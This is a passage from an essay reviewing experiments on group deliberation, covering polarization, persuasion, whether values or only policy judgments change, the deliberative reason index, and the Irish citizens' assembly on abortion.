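A 2012 Finnish experiment on immigration did test this. Researchers surveyed people in the Turku region, scored them from 0 (most opposed to immigration) to 14 (most favourable), and left out those near the middle. They then randomly assigned opponents and supporters to like-minded groups, to mixed groups with four people from each side, or to a control group that only answered surveys. The 207 people who attended heard a short factual briefing and talked for a little over three hours. Moderators read out rules about respecting other opinions and giving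 reasons for one's own.

| Initial view | Group | People | Change in average score | Change among similar controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposed | Mixed | 44 | +1.79 | +0.49 |
| Opposed | Like-minded | 42 | +0.67 | +0.49 |
| In favour | Mixed | 44 | Not significant | −0.51 |
| In favour | Like-minded | 77 | Small rise | −0.51 |

Opponents of immigration changed their views most when they talked to supporters. Opponents who talked only to each other also became more favourable to immigration, the opposite of what happened in Colorado. The researchers concluded that good rules for discussion can prevent polarization even among people who agree.

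The control group's results weaken this conclusion. Opponents in that group, who discussed nothing, moved 0.49 points towards the middle, perhaps because the surveys made them think about the subject, or through regression to the mean. Like-minded discussion therefore added only about 0.18 points to opponents' movement. Supporters in the control group moved 0.51 points towards the middle, while supporters in like-minded groups moved slightly away from it. Compared with the controls, supporters in like-minded groups became more extreme by over half a point, which is group polarization. The researchers call this polarization slight, but they mostly compared people with their own earlier answers rather than with the control group.

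By chance, opponents in the mixed groups also started lower (4.33) than those in the like-minded groups (5.05). Regression to the mean would therefore raise the mixed groups' average more, which could account for some of the difference between 1.79 and 0.67, though probably not most of it.

Discussion seems to have made people more favourable to immigration whichever group they joined. This may be partly because the 86 opponents who attended were less hostile to immigration than the 97 who were invited but stayed away. People may also feel embarrassed to express hostility to immigrants, even in a survey. The researchers doubt that embarrassment explains much, because the answers were anonymous and opponents in like-minded groups kept becoming more favourable after they went home, from 5.72 at the end of the day to 6.15 three weeks later. By then 24 of the 86 opponents had crossed to the favourable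 side of the scale, 11 of them from like-minded groups. No supporter had crossed the other way by the end of the event.

It is hard to predict who will move towards an extreme. Lindell, Bächtiger and colleagues (2017), in *What drives the polarisation and moderation of opinions?*, found that people who became more extreme in the immigration experiment were similar in social background, thinking and feelings to those who became more moderate. The difference may come from unmeasured traits, what happened in each group, or random error.

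*Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions?* reports an experiment in which 187 Finnish speakers discussed the status of the Swedish language in Finland with people who agreed with them. Some groups had discussion rules and a facilitator, and others had neither. Groups without them tended to polarize, while rules and facilitation reduced the effect. Rules and facilitation are also the best available explanation of why the Colorado groups and the Finnish opponents of immigration behaved so differently. Because the same groups had both rules and a facilitator, we can't tell whether one of them would have been enough.

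Khan and Siu make a similar case for deliberative polling in *How College Students Can Depolarize*, but they did not randomly assign participants to different conditions. They studied 541 current and former students from *Shaping Our Future*, the 2021 online poll that Goyal and colleagues later used. Sixty-one per cent were Democrats and 7 per cent were Republicans. Average support moved towards the middle on seven of twelve proposals, three of them significantly: a $15 minimum wage, a minimum wage that varies by region, and a national popular vote for president. All four progressive economic proposals lost support. On several other voting reforms, such as ranked-choice voting, the students moved further towards the side they already favoured.

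Khan and Siu also report that 91 per cent of the students became more moderate on at least one proposal. This is weak evidence that deliberation made them more moderate. If each student had a one in five chance of moving towards the middle on any given proposal, 93 per cent would do so on at least one of the twelve. The poll had no control group to show how much of this movement would have happened without deliberation.

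After the event, the researchers sorted the discussion groups into those with at least one conservative and those with none. Members of groups with a conservative were more likely to become moderate, but even in the other groups only some views became more extreme. The organisers had assigned people to groups at random, which strengthens the comparison. But comparing all members doesn't isolate how a conservative affects the liberals present, because only the first kind of group includes conservatives.

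### Who else is at the table

Even when organisers mix people at random, some groups will lean one way by chance. On 26 June 2010, AmericaSpeaks held town hall meetings in 19 cities on how to reduce the federal budget deficit, and staff used shuffled cards to assign people to tables as they arrived. *When Deliberation Produces Persuasion Rather than Polarization*, by Kevin Esterling, Archon Fung and Taeku Lee, uses this random seating to measure how much a person's views depend on who else is at the table. The data cover 2,793 people at 339 tables, usually of about ten.

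Participants rated six proposals on a five-point scale before and after a day of reading and discussion. The researchers treat each answer as a sum of three parts:

answer = *θ* + *ζ* + *ε*

Here *θ* is the person's general position from left to right, *ζ* is the part of their view on the particular proposal that this position doesn't explain, and *ε* is random error. Persuasion is a change in *θ* or *ζ* that comes from talking to other people.

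Researchers can't observe the three parts separately, but they can estimate them by seating people at random. Suppose a hundred moderates take part, and half are randomly seated at conservative tables and half at liberal ones. Afterwards, those at conservative tables give an average answer of 3.4 and those at liberal tables 3.0. Random error, the briefing and the news affect both groups equally, so the difference of 0.4 must come from the people they sat with. If the moderates at conservative tables have moved right on all the proposals that divide left from right, *θ* has changed. If people at one table have moved together on a single proposal, such as a federal sales tax, in a way that their general positions don't explain, *ζ* has changed.

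The researchers found both kinds of persuasion. The more conservative the others at a person's table were, the further right that person's general position moved. This effect was large and about the same for liberals, moderates and conservatives. People at the same table also tended to move together on individual proposals, whatever their ideology. Among those who found the discussion informative, liberals often became more supportive of spending cuts, and conservatives more supportive of higher taxes on the rich.

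Conservatives did not respond especially strongly to fellow conservatives, nor liberals to fellow liberals, and Esterling and colleagues take this as evidence against group polarization. But that comparison tests only whether the effect is stronger among like-minded people. Even if it isn't, a conservative still ends up further to the right at a conservative table than at a mixed one, which is a mild version of what Sunstein describes.

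The result also depends on the statistical model. With an ordinary regression on each proposal, the make-up of the table had a significant effect on only two of the six, and neither effect remains significant after correcting for six tests. In 2009, Farrar and other researchers found little effect of group make-up using this simpler method. Esterling and colleagues plausibly argue that noise in single answers hides a real effect, and they found the same pattern in a 2007 event on health care in California. Still, the evidence for shared movement on individual proposals is weaker than the evidence for an effect on general position. A persuasive moderator could also make everyone at one table move together, although AmericaSpeaks told moderators to keep their opinions to themselves.

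If the effect is real, a person's view at the end of the day depends partly on which table they happened to sit at. In a room split evenly between left and right, about half of the people at tables of ten will have companions who divide six to three or more unevenly. The study of *Shaping Our Future* also suggests that companions matter, since even silent members moved towards the views they heard most in their group. These differences largely cancel out across hundreds of tables, so the average for the whole room is fairly stable, but each person sits at only one table. To learn what a particular person would conclude after discussion, researchers would have to seat that person with many different groups, which they can't do because the person would remember the earlier conversations.

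### Information and discussion

The 2002 New Haven poll was the first to separate the effect of the formal sessions from the effects of everything around them. Half of the groups discussed the airport first, and the other half discussed tax revenue first. By the middle of the weekend, all 133 participants had received the invitation and briefing booklet and had been able to talk about both issues at home for weeks, but each had discussed only one in a session.

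Nearly all of the change in opinion on sharing tax revenue came from the session on it. According to *Disaggregating the Effects of Deliberation on Policy Attitudes in the United States*, a summary by J-PAL, a research network that specialises in randomized trials, people who had discussed the issue changed their opinions dramatically, while those who had not yet discussed it did not change theirs at all. Participants moved towards voluntary or state-encouraged sharing and away from compulsory sharing and full local control. Farrar and colleagues also worked out which option would beat each of the others in a head-to-head vote. That option changed from state incentives to a voluntary agreement between towns, and in each half of the sample it changed during the period when that half discussed the issue.

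The session had only a slight effect on views about the much-publicised airport issue. Farrar and colleagues think familiar issues leave less room for change. They cite a comparison of seven deliberative polls, in which average opinion changed less when participants knew more beforehand (a correlation of −0.61). But with only seven polls, a correlation at least this strong would arise by chance about 15 times in 100 if there were no real relationship.

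The political theorists Robert Goodin and Simon Niemeyer studied a citizens' jury in Australia and reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. Much of the change in members' views came before they began to debate. On this view, people change their minds mostly by taking in information and thinking privately, and group discussion adds less than its supporters suppose.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Each session in New Haven included both small-group discussion and questions to a panel of experts, so the experiment shows that the session mattered more than the booklet, but not whether participants learned from the experts or from each other. A jury can hear its witnesses before it debates. Hearing experts answer questions may have caused much of the change in both places. The issues and the people also differed, and a jury is too small to settle a general question.

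The Finnish immigration experiment offers a little evidence on whether learning facts changes opinions. The share of correct answers on a knowledge quiz rose from 43 to 63 per cent over the day, by similar amounts in like-minded and mixed groups. Yet opponents of immigration who learned nothing changed their opinions about as much as those who learned something. The briefing had left out the most disputed subjects, such as crime and unemployment, so it may have given people few facts that could change their minds. In the like-minded groups of supporters, only those who learned nothing became more extreme. That fits Sunstein's worry about one-sided talk, but the comparison is between small subgroups that were not randomly assigned.

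Few experiments separate the parts of a deliberative poll in this way. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* cites only two, the New Haven experiment and a later one by Sandefur, Birdsall, Fishkin and Moyo. A clean test of private thought against group discussion would give everyone the same booklet and expert panel, then have half of them discuss the issue in groups while the other half think about it alone for the same length of time.

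### Arguments between participants

*The Role of Persuasion in Deliberative Opinion Change* (Westwood, 2015) examines what people say in discussion that might change minds, using an online deliberative poll held before the 2004 American presidential primaries. The analysis covers 264 people in 15 groups, who could hear but not see each other during five one-hour sessions. Coders went through 75 hours of discussion, recorded whom each speaker addressed, and rated how well speakers justified each statement.

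People seem to argue more carefully when they address a particular person than when they address the whole group. Of 2,332 statements on the topics, about a third answered or addressed a particular person. Three quarters of these gave a reasonable or sophisticated justification, compared with 41 per cent of statements to the whole group.

These personal exchanges were also correlated with changes of opinion on the four issues that Westwood could test. For each justified remark that people received from someone more liberal, their answers moved about 0.2 to 0.3 points in a liberal direction on a five-point scale. Remarks from more conservative people were correlated with shifts of 0.06 to 0.10 points in a conservative direction on three of the issues, and with no detectable shift on the fourth. Gains in knowledge did not predict who changed. There was no general move towards the extremes: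 across nine issues, the average participant became more extreme on 2.4, became less extreme on 2.2, and did not move on the rest.

Westwood concludes that persuasion by peers causes most of the change, but nobody assigned these remarks at random. Speakers choose whom to address and may pick people who already sound unsure. Regression to the mean could also produce some of the pattern. People who start at the conservative end have more liberals around to argue with them, and any random error in their first answer will make them look more liberal in the second. Westwood adjusts for how far each person started from the middle of the group, but not for which side they started on.

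Because of this problem, Esterling and colleagues ignored what people said and looked only at who sat together, since chance decided the seating. This supports a claim about cause and effect, but it can't show which arguments worked. Westwood's method can identify those arguments, though it can't establish that they caused the change. Both studies find that people move towards the views of those they talk to. Goyal and colleagues found that examples and anecdotes strengthen this link, which suggests that how people support a claim matters too.

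The finding on knowledge may not apply to other deliberative polls. This poll covered some of the most prominent issues of 2004, including Iraq and free trade, on which many people already held firm views. Westwood points out that most deliberative polls deal with more obscure questions, where participants start with little information. As in New Haven, new facts may matter most on issues people have hardly thought about.

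### Three rules that may limit convergence

Luskin and colleagues found only slight convergence in their 21 polls, and they think three design features help explain this. Participants make no joint decision, they don't publicly declare their positions by voting or raising hands, and organisers assign them to groups at random. No experiment has varied each of these features within a deliberative poll, but there is some evidence on all three.

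The effect of a joint decision is the hardest to judge. *Deliberation in group decisions* describes a laboratory experiment on social dilemmas, in which each person can gain at the expense of the group. Some groups had to decide unanimously. In others the median vote won, so members could disagree and still reach a decision. Groups tended to agree unanimously under both rules. Discussion also made choices less extreme in both like-minded and mixed groups, but this did not last once people went back to deciding alone. So a group that has to make a decision may converge even when it doesn't have to, and the agreement may not reflect what its members would choose alone. This supports leaving joint verdicts out of deliberative polls. But groups under both rules had to decide, so the comparison can't show how much they would converge if they only talked.

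Keeping positions private probably helps, since Sunstein notes that learning where others stand can shift people's views even without discussion. But the benefit is limited because people also reveal their positions when they speak. The Colorado groups became more extreme and more alike even in their anonymous answers. Esterling and colleagues argue that conformity can't explain their results because participants filled in the last survey privately. That rules out pretending to agree in front of others, but people can adopt the group's view during discussion and still hold it when they answer privately.

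The evidence is strongest that the make-up of groups affects how views change. Opponents of immigration in Finland moved much further in mixed groups than in like-minded ones, and people at the town halls moved towards whichever side their table favoured. Random assignment guards against one-sided groups, but it can't supply views that are missing from the sample, and some of the groups in Khan and Siu's mostly liberal sample had no conservatives. It also doesn't guarantee balance when both sides are present. The Finnish researchers put exactly four opponents and four supporters in every mixed group. If they had drawn groups of eight at random from an evenly divided population, only about 27 per cent would have been balanced.

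## Whether values change or only judgments about policies

Most of the experiments so far measured policy attitudes, which can change while values stay the same. Whether values change too matters for predicting where long reflection would lead. Someone who knew people's present values and the facts could in principle work out where they would end up if reflection only corrected their beliefs, but that knowledge wouldn't be enough if reflection also changed their values.

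### Two ways to reverse a view

Take Rosa, an invented participant whose city wants to charge drivers for entering the centre. She cares a lot about poorer people (an importance of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1) and somewhat about clean air (0.4). On a scale from −1 (very harmful) to +1 (very helpful), she rates the charge at −0.5 for poorer people and +0.5 for the air. A simple model of her attitude multiplies the importance of each value by the effect she expects, and adds the results:

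0.8 × (−0.5) + 0.4 × 0.5 = −0.2

So she opposes the charge. Then a transport researcher tells her group that few poor residents drive into the centre and that the money will pay for buses. Rosa concludes that poorer people would be about as well off as they are now, and her estimate of the effect on them goes from −0.5 to 0:

0.8 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.5 = +0.2

She now supports the charge, although she cares about poorer people and clean air exactly as much as she did before.

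Rosa could have reached the same view without learning any facts. Suppose someone in her group describes living with a child who has asthma, and Rosa comes to care more about clean air (0.8) and less about poorer people (0.4). Her attitude is then 0.4 × (−0.5) + 0.8 × 0.5, which is also +0.2. Her answers to a survey about only the charge would be the same in both cases.

Few people do sums like these, but one value can lead to opposite attitudes, as the model predicts. In a web experiment with 1,724 people, researchers described a choice as furthering a value, as working against it, or in neutral terms. People who strongly held the value favoured the choice if they believed it furthered the value and opposed it if they believed it worked against it.

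### A test for value change

According to *Psychology and Value*, most psychologists think of values as abstract goals that "transcend situations". A real change in a value should therefore affect more than the policy under discussion. Someone who comes to care more about clean air, for example, should also become keener on restricting wood-burning stoves, even if nobody mentioned them. The psychologists Mugny and Pérez describe a case of this kind, in which people who opposed decriminalizing abortion still opposed it after a discussion but became more favourable to contraceptives, which hadn't come up.

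To recognise a change in values, researchers need to ask the same people about their general values, their beliefs about the policy and their views on other policies, before and after deliberation and again some months later. They also need a control group. The answers should then differ according to what has changed:

| What changed | General values | Beliefs about the policy | Views on other policies that involve the same value |
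|---|---|---|---|
| A factual belief | Same | Different | Same |
| Awareness that an existing value applies | Same | The policy now seems relevant to the value | Same |
| A value | Different, and still different months later | Same | Different |
| What people have on their minds | Different at first, then back to normal | Same | Different at first, then back to normal |

Several of these changes can happen at once, and when they do, researchers have to estimate how much each contributed. People may also keep rating "equality" as very important but come to mean something else by it, which a rating scale would miss. Coding survey statements by the values they express, as Gastil and colleagues did, can't replace these measurements, because it classifies the statements and not the people who answer them.

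Even in research directly about values, most studies of change compare matched groups of different people at different times, as Bardi and Goodwin note. One such study compared groups of Finnish schoolchildren and university students from before and after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Those surveyed afterward valued security more and stimulation less. This is reasonable evidence that average values can change quickly after a shock, but it doesn't show which individuals changed or whether arguments could have the same effect.

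### Europolis

Researchers came closer to the full test in Europolis, a 2009 deliberative poll with a random sample from all 27 countries then in the European Union. Participants discussed immigration and climate change in groups of mixed nationality. About 330 of them answered four surveys: some weeks before the event, on arrival, at the end of the weekend, and after the European Parliament elections that June. A control group of about 730 people answered the first and last surveys.

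These averages come from Smets and Isernia, in *The Role of Deliberation in Attitude Change*:

| Question or index | First survey | On arrival | End of weekend | After election | Controls, first and last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth before climate (0–10) | 4.15 | 3.76 | 3.37 | 3.68 | 4.44 → 4.20 |
| Immigration as a cultural threat (0–10) | 5.52 | 5.32 | 5.17 | 5.25 | 5.90 → 5.82 |
| EU membership is good for my country (1–5) | 3.87 | 4.05 | 4.14 | 4.15 | 3.60 → 3.66 |
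| Feeling European (0–10) | 4.67 | 5.20 | 5.35 | 5.25 | 4.27 → 4.34 |
| Political position, left to right (0–10) | 5.10 | Not asked | Not asked | 5.22 | 5.22 → 5.24 |

Participants became more willing to put the climate before economic growth, while their average left-right position hardly changed. This looks like a change in policy attitudes without a change in values, but left-right position is only a rough guide to how much people care about the environment, so a change in environmental values could have gone unnoticed. Half of the shift on climate happened before participants arrived.

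Feeling European is an identity, closer to a value than to a policy attitude, and it changed. Between the first and last surveys, the feeling rose 0.51 points (about a quarter of a standard deviation) more among participants than among controls, for whom it rose slightly. Most of the rise came before the weekend began. Being chosen for a European event may have been enough to make people feel more European, and the last survey came too soon to show whether the feeling lasted.

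Smets and Isernia compared how well education, factual knowledge and "predispositions" explained people's attitudes. By predispositions they mean stable leanings, such as feeling European or being hostile to immigrants. These were the best predictor on every topic, among both participants and controls. Factual knowledge made little difference, although participants' average score on a quiz of six difficult questions rose from 1.18 to 2.12.

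They also conclude that the effect of deliberation depended on the topic. They think participants' beliefs about the EU and climate change became more complex and nuanced. But on immigration, deliberation strengthened predispositions, so participants' attitudes came to match how hostile or sympathetic they already were towards immigrants. If so, people who weigh the same arguments carefully may end up further apart on emotive questions and less predictable on technical ones.

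The figures support this only weakly. Among participants, the link between feeling European and thinking that EU membership was good weakened by about a tenth of its initial strength from each survey to the next, a small but statistically significant change. The link between hostility to immigrants and seeing immigration as a cultural threat strengthened by about 5 per cent each time, which could easily be chance. This link was much stronger among participants than among controls, but in Smets and Isernia's equation that difference is for the first survey, before anyone had deliberated. On climate change, one of their two models shows no change in how closely attitudes followed left–right position.

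Their measure of hostility to immigrants also includes no questions about what people value. Three of its six questions are about policy, such as whether illegal immigrants should have access to the national health service, and the other three are about supposed facts, such as whether immigration increases crime. If this measure came to predict people's other views on immigration better, their opinions had become more consistent with each other, which could happen without any change in their values.

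In *How Deliberation Changes Policy Attitudes*, Luskin and Mohanty use the same poll in a way that better suits the question. They relate attitudes on immigration to economic conservatism and traditionalism, and attitudes on climate change to economic conservatism and environmentalism. They then ask whether the influence of these values depends on how much people learned and how different their discussion partners were. This approach measures values separately from opinions on the topic. To find out whether the values themselves changed, researchers would also have to compare participants' answers on these scales before and after deliberation, and do the same for the controls.

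Isernia thinks deliberation often helps people work out which policies fit the ideology they already have. In the Missions Publiques interview *Deliberation made citizens more aware of where their true beliefs are*, he says many people struggle to match their political preferences to their ideological position, and gives immigration as an example. Before the weekend of deliberation, less-educated people on the left were slightly more negative about immigrants than their better-educated counterparts. The less-educated group was also the most likely to adjust its attitudes in three of four statistical models.

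These participants may have discovered what their own principles implied, or they may have learned what people on the left are supposed to think. Regression to the mean could also produce part of the pattern.

### Do people's preferences fit their reasons?

Other researchers ask participants to sort many statements about an issue from "most agree" to "most disagree". In *The Ends of Deliberation*, Niemeyer and Dryzek (2007) use such answers to judge whether people's preferences fit their reasons. They argue that the more similarly two people see an issue, the more similar their policy preferences should be.

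The deliberative reason index turns this into a single number. Participants rate 20 to 40 statements, called considerations, and rank a handful of policy options. For each pair of participants, researchers calculate how closely their ratings of the considerations agree (*c*) and how closely their rankings of the options agree (*p*). Both are correlations, which run from −1 for opposite answers to 1 for identical ones. In the simple form that Flechtner (2026) gives in *The Deliberative Deficit*, the index is

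1 − 2 × (the average of |*c* − *p*| over all pairs)

The index is 1 if agreement on the options always matches agreement on the considerations, and near 0 if people answer at random. Here is an invented group of three:

| Pair | Considerations, before and after | Options, before | Gap | Options, after | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ida and Joe | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Ida and Lena | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
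| Joe and Lena | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.1 |

The average gap falls from 0.5 to 0.1, so the index rises from 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0 to 1 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.8. It rises even though Ida and Lena now agree less about the policy options, because they had agreed about them more than their reasons justified.

A real case is a citizens' jury on the Bloomfield Track, a rough road through the Daintree rainforest in Australia. *How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2023) reports that the index rose from −0.07 to 0.49, so the average gap roughly halved. Before the jury met, its members already agreed about many of the considerations but disagreed about whether to pave the road, close it or leave it alone. The researchers attribute this disagreement to misleading claims by both environmental and development interests, which had divided people into camps. By the end, members' preferences reflected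 the considerations they had already agreed on.

This may be the best example of deliberation bringing out values that people already had, although the data come from only 12 people. The index rose in 16 of the 19 forums in the same study. In an experiment in Uppsala, Sweden, it rose in two groups that deliberated but not in a control group that only answered the surveys. However, the analysis includes only 387 of the 722 people who deliberated in the 19 forums, and their answers may not represent everyone's.

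In *Deliberative reason and the effect of minipublic configurations*, Veri and Niemeyer (2025) extended this to 22 minipublics with 427 people. On average, the index rose by 0.89 standard deviations, a large effect. The rise was statistically significant in 14 minipublics and smaller in five. The index fell in the other three, significantly in one.

It rose most in two kinds of minipublic. In one, ordinary citizens met for a long time, started with group-building exercises, held no vote and had little influence on policy. In the other, ordinary citizens had real influence over a simple question, such as what to do about a bridge. It rose little or fell where people with a direct stake had real influence, and in short events that held a vote without group-building first. In Valsamoggia, Italy, an improvised vote seems to have turned participants into partisans. These patterns come from few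 cases, and none of the 22 minipublics combined group-building with a vote, so we can't tell whether group-building would help participants handle a vote better.

A single index score for all the considerations can't show whether values or factual beliefs changed, because the considerations include both. In the Bloomfield Track case, one statement was that nobody should be allowed to develop World Heritage areas, which is mostly a value judgment. Another was that erosion from the road was permanently damaging coral reefs, which is a factual claim. Researchers could instead calculate the index from the value statements alone.

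The index also doesn't show whether people revised their rankings to fit their considerations or the reverse. People in the invented group revised their rankings, but the index would have risen just as much if they had kept their rankings and talked themselves into considerations that justified them. Flechtner reports that in human assemblies on three topics, average agreement rose by 0.104 on the options and by 0.077 on the considerations, and takes this to mean that participants updated their preferences to fit considerations they shared. That is plausible, but both kinds of agreement grew, and averages can't show which came first.

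Niemeyer and colleagues argue that conformity can't explain the rises in the index, because people who give in to the group would agree on a policy without agreeing on the reasons, which would lower the index. They accept that the index could rise if people conformed on both, but point out that preferences also came to fit considerations better among pairs of participants who continued to disagree. This is a good reply to the idea that everyone adopted the majority view, but a weaker one to the possibility that participants learned from the briefing which reasons are supposed to go with which policies. The researchers found no sign that expert framing had this effect, and say they would see nothing wrong with people accepting an expert's framework on reflection.

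*deliberr*, a software package for calculating the index (Kreia Umbelino and Veri, 2026), includes a test that shuffles the data to see whether the match between considerations and policies could be due to chance. A group can pass this test even if its members chose their policies first and then found reasons to fit them.

The index can also rise while people still disagree about values. Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006), in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*, argue that people can keep different values, beliefs and preferences while agreeing at a higher level, for example that both sides' values are legitimate. In Northern Ireland, someone with a British identity might come to accept that an Irish identity rests on good reasons, without adopting it. Their own values would be the same, but their view of other people's values, which few surveys measure, would have changed.

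### Putting a price on nature

Environmental economists face a similar problem when they ask people how much they would pay to protect a wetland or a species. Many people have never considered the question, so they may have no figure in mind. In deliberative valuation, participants learn about the wetland or species and discuss it before they answer.

The environmental researcher Jasper Kenter and colleagues distinguish "transcendental" values, which are broad principles and life goals, from "contextual" values, which are judgments of how much a particular thing matters. Someone may have cared about fairness to future generations for decades and still have no view on what a salt marsh is worth. In discussion, people work out how their broad principles apply, and so form a contextual value they didn't have before. On this account, deliberation can create contextual values without changing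 transcendental ones.

Two small studies measured participants' viewpoints before and after such discussions. In one, 30 people in New York State met in 2005 to discuss whether to allow oil drilling in the Arctic National Wildlife Refuge. Their rankings of statements became more favourable to the environment, and they became more willing to give up the economic benefits of drilling. But most had leaned strongly towards the environment from the start, so they may have been following the majority in their group, as Sunstein's theory predicts. Many also left with new questions and doubts, which suggests their new preferences weren't settled.

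Researchers found a different pattern when small groups discussed climate change. Participants' preferences about what to do became more similar, but none of the distinct sets of values the researchers had identified disappeared. Values did shift somewhat, but not in line with preferences, so preferences matched values less closely afterwards.

This result is the opposite of what Niemeyer and colleagues usually find. The two measures differ, and people who compromise may reasonably accept a policy that doesn't fit their own values best. Still, the result shows that people can converge on a policy without converging on values, and that deliberation doesn't guarantee better agreement between values and preferences.

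### People who don't notice that they have changed

Researchers tested how accurately people report changes in their own views in two Finnish minipublics, one of 135 people who discussed nuclear power in 2006 and the other of the 207 people in the 2012 immigration experiment. After the discussions, they asked participants whether their position had changed, and compared the replies with participants' answers to policy questions before and after.

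| | Nuclear power | Immigration |
|---|---|---|
| Said their position had changed | 22% | 21% |
| Average number of questions on which they switched sides, if they said it had changed | 2.8 of 8 | 3.1 of 14 |
| The same, if they said it had not | 1.8 of 8 | 1.9 of 14 |
| Correlation between saying it had changed and becoming more extreme | −0.32 | −0.20 |

People who said their views had changed switched sides more often than those who said they hadn't, but even the second group switched on nearly two questions on average. People who became more extreme were especially likely to say their views had stayed the same. Awareness of change was no better in mixed groups than in like-minded ones, and no better in groups that wrote a joint statement than in groups that voted by secret ballot.

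This doesn't prove that people fail to notice their own changes. Someone who goes from "somewhat agree" to "totally agree" has become more extreme, but could fairly say that their position is the same. Some of the switches must also be noise. In the researchers' weakest result, how far people moved for or against the topic had correlations of only 0.07 and 0.19 with saying they had changed. But the researchers counted moves in one direction as positive and in the other as negative, and asked people only whether they had changed. If the participants who noticed a change had moved equally in both directions, the correlation would be near zero even if everyone were perfectly aware of their own changes.

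Even allowing for these objections, many people notice a clear reversal in their views but miss smaller shifts, particularly towards a stronger version of what they already thought. One natural way to decide whether a change of values is legitimate is to ask people afterwards whether they endorse it, and these missed shifts make that test less reliable. Someone who believes they have always held a view can endorse the view but not the change, because they don't know there was one. We can learn little from their approval about whether good reasons, a moving story or group pressure changed their mind.

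People whose values have changed judge the change by their new values. If Rosa now cares more about clean air, she will probably approve of the change, and she would probably approve even if a misleading film had caused it. Her approval would be better evidence if she first saw her earlier answers, learned what had influenced her, and could talk to people who had reached different views. It would be better still if she had said in advance which influences she would accept. The Finnish participants had no chance to make such comparisons, so most of them couldn't have given informed approval even if someone had asked.

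### Revealed, formed or altered

Deliberation most plausibly works mainly by revealing existing values when people have firm values that bear on an issue but haven't connected the two. The Bloomfield Track jurors already agreed on many considerations, and their preferences shifted to match. The less-educated left-wing participants in Europolis may have done something similar. In such cases, anyone who knows what people care about should be able to predict the results of deliberation fairly easily.

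Answering an unfamiliar question is better described as forming values than as revealing them. In a laboratory study by Lee and Holyoak (2024), people rated two options while deciding between them, and the ratings moved apart before people reported their choice. Larger shifts went with faster, more confident and more consistent choices. The shifts then partly faded, as did the changes in opinion among participants in America in One Room over a longer period. "Value" in the laboratory study means only how much someone likes an option, so the study supports the idea that people form specific judgments as they decide, but doesn't show that they form new principles.

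The view that deliberation alters people's deeper values has the least direct support. Ammann argues that realistic models of human values should treat them as malleable, and the Finnish students' response to the 2001 attacks is consistent with that. But evidence that values change over a lifetime or after a shock doesn't show that a weekend of discussion changes them. The best candidate for such a change in a deliberative poll is the rise in feeling European, but most of that rise happened before the discussions began.

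Short deliberation probably leads people mostly to correct beliefs, apply values they already have and form judgments about things they had hardly considered, while their general values change little. Confidence that general values change little should be modest, because researchers in Manchester didn't repeat their questions about values, the Europolis index of hostility to immigrants contains no direct questions about values, and the deliberative reason index combines values with beliefs. Small changes in values could therefore have gone undetected in all three cases.

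Small changes in values could also add up over a longer process. If each round of discussion changed someone's values too little for them to notice, they could eventually hold values they would have rejected at the start, without remembering ever changing their mind. It is unknown whether such changes would add up or cancel out, because nobody has measured the same people's values through repeated rounds of deliberation. Citizens' assemblies on moral questions last longer than a weekend and deal with values more openly, but they usually measure opinions on laws rather than values.

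## Citizens' assemblies on moral questions

Citizens' assemblies last long enough to show whether changes of view build up from one round of discussion to the next, and some have dealt with questions on which people's deepest convictions conflict. An Irish assembly discussed abortion over five weekends in 2016 and 2017, and a French one discussed the end of life over nine sessions in 2022 and 2023. Both ended in votes, which are much better documented than members' initial beliefs.

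### Abortion in Ireland

In 1983, Irish voters added the Eighth Amendment to their constitution. It recognised the right to life of the unborn, which in effect banned abortion, and only another referendum could change it. By 2016, polls showed strong support for reform. A new minority government needed the backing of an independent member of parliament who had made the issue a condition of his or her support, so it put abortion first on the agenda of a new citizens' assembly.

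A market research company recruited the assembly's 99 members door to door, with quotas for sex, age, social class and region (Farrell, Suiter and colleagues, 2020, *When mini-publics and maxi-publics coincide*). The company turned away anyone who had campaigned on the assembly's topics or planned to. An earlier Irish convention had included 33 politicians, but the assembly had none (Suiter, 2018, in *Symposium*). Mary Laffoy, a former Supreme Court judge, chaired the assembly.

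According to Laffoy's account of the programme, published by Ireland's parliament (Oireachtas, 2017), members spent about 80 hours in session and heard 25 experts. Members had asked for much of the evidence themselves, such as evidence on what happens to Irish women who travel to Britain for abortions. After an overview of ethical reasoning, they heard pro-life and pro-choice arguments about the moral status of the foetus. Six women described how the amendment had affected their pregnancies, and 17 advocacy groups made their case and took questions. The public sent in over 13,000 submissions, and members set aside time to discuss a random sample of them.

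Members voted by secret ballot, and a simple majority of those voting decided each question. Eighty-seven per cent voted against keeping the existing article in full. Fifty-six per cent wanted to replace or amend it rather than delete it, and 57 per cent wanted the new text to give parliament explicit power to legislate. Members then considered 13 possible grounds for a legal abortion. Support ranged from 99 per cent for a real and substantial physical risk to the woman's life to 64 per cent for no restriction as to reasons. Seventy-two per cent supported allowing abortion for socioeconomic reasons.

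The 64 per cent who voted for access without restriction as to reasons disagreed about time limits. newDemocracy's *Citizens' Assembly abortion voting more nuanced than it first appeared* (2017) explains that members could choose a limit of 12 weeks, 22 weeks or none for each ground. According to Her.ie, 52 members voted for access without restriction as to reasons, 29 voted against and six gave no opinion. Of the 52, 25 chose 12 weeks, 23 chose 22 weeks and four chose no limit. So only 27 of the 81 who took a side wanted unrestricted access after 12 weeks.

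IACL-AIDC Blog's *Symposium* (2018) criticises the ballot for offering only well-established legal approaches. Once members had agreed to liberalise the law, they could have spent several more meetings working out how. The ballot shows which of the approaches offered members preferred, but not what they might have designed themselves.

### How members' views moved

The organisers didn't allow researchers to ask members about abortion until the third weekend, so there is no record of what members thought about it before hearing evidence. The researchers did ask from the start whether the constitution should change. Members' answers to the two questions were fairly closely related, with a correlation of 0.54 when both scales run in the same direction. The table shows average support for change on a scale from 1 to 5. The abortion averages are calculated from the published number of members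 who gave each answer.

| Weekend | Constitution in general, Saturday → Sunday | Constitutional position on abortion, Saturday → Sunday |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.63 → 3.86 | Not asked |
| 2 | 3.68 → 3.87 | Not asked |
| 3 | 3.75 → 3.88 | 3.85 → 4.10 |
| 4 | 3.99 → 4.20 | 4.23 → 4.33 |
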